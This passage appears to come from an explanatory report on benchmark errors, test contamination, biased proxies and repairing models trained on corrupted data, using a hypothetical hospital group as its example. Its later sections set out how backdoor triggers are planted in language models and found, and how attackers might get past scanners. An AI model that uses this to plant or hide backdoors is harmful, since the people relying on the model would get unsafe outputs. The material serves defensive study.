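| Test set | Items examined closely | Items with faults | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 138 of 500 | 82 | 59% of those examined, at least 16% of the whole |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 286 of 731 | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% of the whole |
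| FrontierMath (mathematics) | All 350 | 147 | 42% of the whole |
| BIRD Mini-Dev (database queries) | All 498 | 263 | 53% of the whole |
| Spider 2.0-Snow (database queries) | 121 of 547 | 76 | 63% of those with public answers |

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a bug in a real open-source program, and the model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the description, such as a particular function name. Three experts had reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, but they had missed these flaws.

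Choosing problems that a model fails is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct answers, but it tends to miss tests that accept wrong answers, because a model would pass those. The 16% is therefore a minimum. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, has the same limitation. Its corrections came mainly from questions that one system answered confidently but got no marks for, and the paper states that the error rate of the whole set is still unknown.

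OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how a filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own view, so the two reviews were not fully independent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

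OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. Sound tasks can account for at most 70 percentage points of that, so at least 10 must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. On others, models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

FrontierMath consists of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors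 in 42% of problems*.

Correcting errors in a test set can change how systems rank. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) examines tests in which a system turns an ordinary question into a database query. One question was about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counted kindergarten. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD, one of these tests, and retested 16 systems. Some moved by up to nine places, and one went from 7th to 1st as its score rose from 62% to 81%. The sample is small, so the changes on the full test could be larger or smaller. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that about 37% of BIRD's questions still had errors after a clean-up in November 2025.

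Medical benchmarks may be among the most flawed. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major problems in 25.7% of all tasks, 41.5% of medical ones and 13.2% of mathematical ones. These figures are less certain than those from human audits. On one coding benchmark, a version of the agent found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had independently fixed, and 58% of its findings strictly matched that list. The list was incomplete, so more of the findings may be valid. The medical figure gives the hospital group good reason to check a public benchmark before using it, although 41.5% is not a measured error rate.

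### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means a model has trained on questions or answers from the test. A team can cause this by splitting its own data badly, but a public test can also end up in a model's training data without any mistake by the people running the test. The coding problems in SWE-bench come from public repositories, which many model developers use for training. Those repositories contain the corrected code, and the release notes may describe the correction.

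OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt three other models about each problem. It gave GPT-5 the answer and 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model assessed how much the other model recalled, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and the exact code change from the problem's ID number alone.

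Such recall is good evidence that a model has seen a problem, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score. A model may also have seen a problem that it fails to recall. Another sign of exposure was that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty problems that the company had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model mentioned the software release that introduced it in its written reasoning.

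Other detectors use the model's probabilities. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) covers four kinds. Generation-based methods have the model continue a test question. Perturbation-based methods compare a question with an altered version, on the theory that a model favours wording it has seen. Reference-based methods compare the model with another model, and reference-free methods rely on the model's own output. As the title indicates, such detection is fragile in reasoning models.

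Reinforcement learning makes contamination especially hard to detect. It rewards a model for good answers that the model writes itself, so the model may learn to solve a test question without learning to reproduce its text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors did little better than random guessing on this kind of contamination. Its own method, which looks for answers that have become unusually uniform, improved AUC by up to 30%.

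Prevention is more dependable if developers cooperate. Test creators can put a unique random code, called a canary string, in every file so that developers can find and remove copies from their training data. This fails if a developer doesn't search for the code or if someone copies the questions without it. Password-protecting the files keeps ordinary crawlers out.

The hospital group could also add questions about three invented drugs, each with a dose chosen at random from 20 possibilities. A model that has never seen the test would guess all three doses with a probability of only

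(1/20)³ = 1/8,000

The drugs have to be fictional, because a false dose for a real one could do harm if the file leaked.

### Private and renewed test sets

Keeping a test private reduces contamination, but it also means fewer people can check for mistakes. FrontierMath has published only 12 of its problems, and errors affected 42% of the original set. Publication doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since SWE-bench Verified contained errors even though anyone could inspect it. A private test may also be accessible to a model developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, so outsiders have to trust that OpenAI keeps them out of training.

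Writing and checking good private test questions takes a lot of expert time. If a pharmacist needs 20 minutes to write a question and a colleague needs 10 minutes to check it, 1,000 questions take 500 hours. Replacing a quarter of them each year takes another 125 hours a year. A group that tests an outside company's model online gives that company a copy of the questions, so the two should agree beforehand that the company will not train on them.

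New questions can expose contamination as well as prevent it. If a model scores 92% on last year's questions and 80% on this year's, it may have been trained on the old ones. The group should first check that the new questions aren't simply harder, for example by giving both sets to pharmacists who have seen neither.

Epoch AI has tested models on 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. Computers can check the proofs, but an AI wrote 18 of the formal problem statements, and Epoch warns that these may contain errors. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, so a full run could cost as much as $20,400. Such tests also become less useful as their problems are solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that each problem in a related collection of open problems is removed once someone solves it,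 and that no percentage scores are reported for the collection.

### When accurate data stand for the wrong thing

A proxy is a quantity that people measure because the thing they care about is harder to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that selected patients with complex health needs for extra help. The program predicted each patient's future health-care costs and used that prediction as a proxy for need.

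Even accurate cost records could mislead about how ill patients were. Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised their share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that models predicted costs equally well for both groups. In a hypothetical example, two patients are equally ill, but one costs $9,000 a year and the other $6,000 because he can't easily reach a clinic. If help goes to anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, a model that predicts both costs exactly still leaves out the second patient. The fault shows only when someone compares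 the scores with a separate measure of illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

Changing the prediction target so that it was no longer based only on cost or only on future illness cut the bias by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. The size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that tools of this type affect more than 200 million people in the United States, but *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

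### Lost metadata and new uses

An analyst has to know what each value means to notice a bad proxy. That information is usually in the metadata, the description of a dataset's structure, purpose and collection method. Wang, Irion and colleagues mention that a missing zero in medical data could mean either a healthy measurement or an oversight. Suppose a laboratory leaves a result blank when it finds none of a substance, but a ward leaves it blank when nobody did the test. If their hospital group merges the two files and loses the source column, it can no longer tell healthy patients from untested ones.

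Someone can also alter metadata without touching the data. If an attacker changes the recorded approval date of an old guideline, the document still matches its hash but now appears current. The group's signed manifest should cover the metadata too. The NSA recommends checking that metadata are complete and consistent before training, and filling gaps from reference data or trusted outside sources. The group should mark any metadata it fills in, as with estimated doses.

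Data can also lose their meaning when people use them for a new purpose. The tests in SWE-bench Pro came from open-source projects, where programmers wrote each one to check a particular change. A test can reasonably require a specific function name when it checks only that change, but it becomes unfair when the benchmark applies it to every possible solution.

The pharmacy log could cause a similar problem. Pharmacists may record the size of the package for billing, so an entry of 30 tablets is weak evidence of how many the doctor told the patient to take. Summaries can also hide brief events. Wang, Irion and colleagues give the example of weekly averages that hide a burst of fraudulent transactions, and monthly totals could likewise hide a single day of dangerous doses. Before reusing a dataset, the group should ask the people who created it what they recorded and why, and check whether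 the original permission covers the new use.

### Reviewing a conclusion

A reviewer should first check who has access to the test set. The people who train the model should see its scores but not the questions or reference answers, and changing a reference answer should require two people. The group should also log every test run, because picking the best of many models by test score inflates the winner's score.

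Next, a pharmacist answers a random sample of the questions again without seeing the reference answers. If 12 of 200 reference answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 6%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. The sample has to include questions the model got right. If the group corrects reference answers only for questions its own model got wrong, that model's score can rise but never fall. The pharmacist also shouldn't know where the questions came from. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of tests in Icelandic, acknowledges that its annotators may have been biased because they knew some tests were machine-translated or synthetic.

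The report on the model should state in one sentence what each important variable stands for, such as "cost means money spent, which we use as a sign of illness". Someone who knows the subject can then name cases where the variable doesn't match what it stands for, and the group can test those cases separately.

Scores also need a margin of error. Suppose two models take the same 1,000 questions and disagree in correctness on 60, with the first model right on 35 and the second on 25. The first scores one percentage point higher, but if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. Results for single drugs are even less certain. A model that answers all 20 questions about a drug correctly could still have an error rate of nearly 14%, because

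0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%

Adding questions would reduce this uncertainty but not the effect of wrong reference answers. *SALUS* concludes that annotation errors on BIRD make it impossible to rank two systems whose scores are within 5.09 percentage points of each other. It recommends comparing systems on a human-verified subset. Its automatic audit costs about three cents per task.

Finally, someone outside the team should repeat the analysis, preferably by writing their own script from the original data and the written question. Rerunning the team's script would catch a copying mistake but repeat any error in the script. If the two analysts get different answers, they can compare their counts step by step to find where the analyses diverge.

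## Tracing and removing corrupted data after training

Sometimes a team learns about bad data only after training a model on it. Suppose a doctor reports that a hospital group's model recommended 50 mg of a drug whose usual dose is 5 mg. The group should first ask the same question with the retrieval store switched off. If the answer is then correct, the cause is probably a stored document, which is easy to remove. If the model still gives the wrong dose, it probably learned the error in training.

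### The order of work

1. Preserve the evidence. Save the question, the full prompt, the answer and the model version, and copy the datasets, manifests and logs to storage that the pipeline team can't edit. The bad entries are the best guide to finding others like them, so nobody should delete them before copying them.
2. Stop ingestion. Pause imports from every suspected source, cancel scheduled training runs and stop the model from answering questions about doses.
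3. Identify the last trusted version, which is the newest dataset version that matches its signed manifest and predates the first suspect entry.
4. Find every model and dataset that used the suspect data.
5. Decide which models to repair and how.
6. Repair them.
7. Retest with the question that exposed the fault, reworded versions of it and the ordinary test set.

The lineage log largely determines what the later steps cost. Suppose the wrong dose came from a batch of 5,000 answers that a labelling company delivered in March, and retraining costs $36,000 per model. If the log records that two of the group's six models used the batch, retraining them costs $72,000. Without the log, all six are suspect, and retraining them costs $216,000. The group also has to search all 50,000 answers in the training set for bad examples, instead of the 5,000 in the batch.

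The log must also cover data the models produced. An affected model may have written practice questions for another model, and the wrong doses it gave may already be in the pharmacy log.

### The recall of LAION-5B

Corrupted data are harder to recall when they are public. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the public dataset LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse images. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and child-protection organisations confirmed many of them. LAION, the non-profit that published the dataset, withdrew it that month.

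LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, at the end of August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford. That is about 0.00004% of the number of links that remain, 5.5 billion, so checking a random sample would almost certainly have missed them. Matching finds only images that those organisations already know about.

Withdrawing the list didn't delete the images people had already downloaded or the smaller datasets they had made from it. LAION urged users to switch to the new version and pointed out that they could compare it with their copies to find what to remove. Anyone could download the original, so LAION had no way to make sure every user did this.

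The new list also did not change existing models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, had trained on part of LAION-5B, and Thiel recommended withdrawing models based on it that lacked safeguards. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face eight months later, in August 2024, but other people still had copies. Runway said it was retiring an unmaintained model as planned. The hospital group can avoid some of these problems by keeping a register of everyone who receives its data or models and requiring them to agree to delete withdrawn versions.

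### From a bad answer back to the data

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. One approach gives every example z an influence I(z), the rate at which the model's error on a chosen answer changes as z gets more weight in training. If the group removes a set of examples M and retrains, the predicted change in error is

change ≈ −Σ I(z), summing over every example z in M

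When the chosen answer is the wrong dose, training examples that made that answer more likely have a negative influence. Removing them should raise the error measured against that answer, making the model less likely to give the wrong dose.

Calculating influence exactly is difficult for large models, so most methods approximate it. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) found a way to calculate it exactly for a particular training run. They tested their predictions by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.96 for a small image model and 0.97 for a language model with two billion parameters. Earlier methods reached 0.25 for the image model and did no better than chance for the language model.

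To achieve this accuracy, the method works backwards through the whole training run, which takes about as much computing as the training itself. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that it must do this again for every answer under study. They reduce the computing needed by combining several answers in one pass, but they tested this only on models of up to 92 million parameters. If the hospital group already suspects one batch, retraining without it would be a better use of computing, since this tests the suspicion directly and may also repair the model.

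Adding up the influence of each example could also mislead when the bad examples work together. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor and an attacker planted 500, removing any 100 might change almost nothing, while removing all 500 would prevent the backdoor. Ilyas and Engstrom removed examples at random, so their results don't show how well the method handles such a group.

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to look for training examples that the model represents similarly to the bad output. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) record the model's internal state at the end of a prompt and the adjustment that would make the first word of the response more likely. They then rank training examples by how closely they match the bad output on both. The table shows the share of the top 100 examples that were corrupted, for a 7-billion-parameter model.

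| Method | Backdoor | False fact about silver |
|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 5% | 10% |
| Approximate influence function | 5.3% | 34.7% |
| LESS, a later influence method | 8.5% | 17.7% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 99.9% | 93.9% |

The near-perfect scores may not hold up against a careful attacker. Every backdoor example began with the same two letters and had its response changed in much the same way, so the model probably represented the examples similarly. An example can also resemble the bad output without having caused it.

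In another test, on a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model with 5,000 training examples, the new method took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, the new method would need about 22,000 hours, or two and a half years, to process 260 million pretraining documents on the same hardware.

All of these methods need a bad answer to trace. If nobody has seen the backdoor triggered, the group can trace only normal answers, which lead back to normal data.

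### Looking for a backdoor without its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs the model's files but no example of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, which often include poisoned examples with their triggers. It then tries recurring strings from these outputs in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from the normal answer, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

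The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed phrase, and five of six whose backdoor produced insecure code. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which helps the scanner find it. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

There were no false alarms among 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

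The final step also needs a way to score the change in behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for backdoors that produce a fixed phrase and another for those that produce insecure code, so finding a backdoor that changes doses would probably require a third. They also warn that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore partial triggers, and that some triggers depend on context rather than a fixed phrase.

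*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a trigger of that kind, which activates when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test used shorter outputs and a single sampling setting, so it didn't test the full scanner, but it suggests that such triggers leak much less often. Comparing the suspect model's internal activity with another model's made the one related output stand out.

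Defenders may even be able to find a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the parameters alone. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and in 10 of 12 where the attacker had retrained the relevant layers on clean data to disguise them. Attackers who trained against the statistic could push the trigger out of first place overall. Both models in the main test had fewer than 400 million parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on larger ones.

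The hospital group should scan any model it downloads, because a positive result is a good reason to reject the model, but a negative result is only weak evidence of safety, particularly if an attacker knows how the scanner works.

### What each repair removes

Further training on clean data is the simplest repair. It does not reliably remove backdoors, but it works better against general damage to accuracy. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that reduced an image model's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from full retraining, but usually failed against attacks on specific targets.

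Targeted unlearning uses the corrupted examples to undo their effects. Some methods reverse the training steps those examples caused, and others weaken the parameters that matter most to them. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, including continued training on clean data. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. This was generous, since a real team rarely finds every poisoned example. No method matched retraining across the attacks, and in the accuracy experiment, reversing the training steps left the model guessing at random. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

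Some unlearning methods hid the effects of corrupted data without removing them. A common check is whether a model's error on a deleted example is still suspiciously low, as it would be if the model retained the example's influence. Most of the methods seemed to pass. Pawelczyk and colleagues had also added faint random noise to some training examples and recorded it. A model trained without the noise should show no correlation with it, but the models still did after unlearning.

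They suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than ordinary ones do, so a small amount of computation may not be enough to move them back. The movement is also in a direction that clean examples barely affect, so clean training does little to reverse it. They tested these explanations only in much simpler models.

The group can test for hidden behaviour by fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model on a few of the removed examples. If the copy quickly starts giving the wrong dose again on questions outside those examples, and a clean model given the same training does not, the repair probably suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

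Full retraining removes the influence of all the data the group leaves out, but not of bad examples it hasn't found. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when attackers had manipulated 1% of the data, identifying 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining without them was not enough. If an attacker planted 400 wrong answers in the March batch and the group found 320, retraining on the rest would leave 80 in the data, and 80 were enough to create a backdoor in some of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. The group should therefore drop the whole batch, even though most of its answers may be good.

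Unlearning can sometimes do better than retraining when much of the poison is still unknown. In the same study, a method that weakens selected parameters removed a simple image backdoor with only 10% of the manipulated data identified. All the poisoned images shared a trigger, so weakening the parameters that responded to it in the identified images probably disabled it for the rest. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later refined this method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But the original version was among the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so its success against one backdoor doesn't predict how well it will work against another.

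An attacker may also interfere with the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that an attacker can craft training data to make later unlearning much slower, which matters if a team has planned for a quick repair.

Returning to a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved earlier in training, avoids most of these problems. A checkpoint saved before the model first trained on the bad batch can't be affected by it, so the group can repeat the later training from there without that batch. This works only if the group trains in stages and records which data each stage used. If it shuffles all its data together, the model may train on bad examples in the first few steps, leaving no useful checkpoint.

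### Choosing a repair for the hospital group

Suppose the group fine-tuned its model in ten stages, with one batch of 5,000 answers in each, at $4,000 a stage. The bad batch was the seventh. The costs and chances here are invented:

- Further clean training costs $4,000 and has a 30% chance of passing the retest.
- Targeted unlearning costs $8,000, including an engineer's time, and has a 40% chance.
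- Returning to the checkpoint saved after stage six means repeating stages eight to ten, for $12,000.
- Full retraining means repeating nine stages, for $36,000.

Each retest takes $6,000 of pharmacists' time. The last two repairs always pass, assuming that the other batches are clean. If one of the first two fails, the group moves on to the cheapest repair that is sure to work, so with a chance p of passing,

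expected cost = repair + retest + (1 − p) × cost of the fallback and its retest

| Repair | Expected cost without a checkpoint | Expected cost with a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Further clean training | $39,400 | $22,600 |
| Targeted unlearning | $39,200 | $24,800 |
| Return to the checkpoint | Not possible | $18,000 |
| Full retraining | $42,000 | $42,000 |

Without a checkpoint, unlearning looks slightly cheaper than full retraining. But the table leaves out the chance that a repair passes the retest and the backdoor survives. If that chance is 5%, the $2,800 saving is worthwhile only if a surviving backdoor would do less than

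$2,800 / 0.05 = $56,000

of harm. A tenfold overdose could easily do more, so the group should retrain.

Using the checkpoint avoids this trade-off because the safer repair is also the cheapest, saving $24,000 compared with full retraining. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a checkpoint from each of the ten stages would cost less than $3 a month. To resume training exactly, the group would also need to save the training program's other settings, which would take several times as much space.

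None of the group's own checkpoints would help if the wrong dose came from the web text used to train the model it started with. The group can't afford to repeat that training, so it would have to switch to another developer's model and run all ten stages again, for $40,000 plus the cost of the retest.
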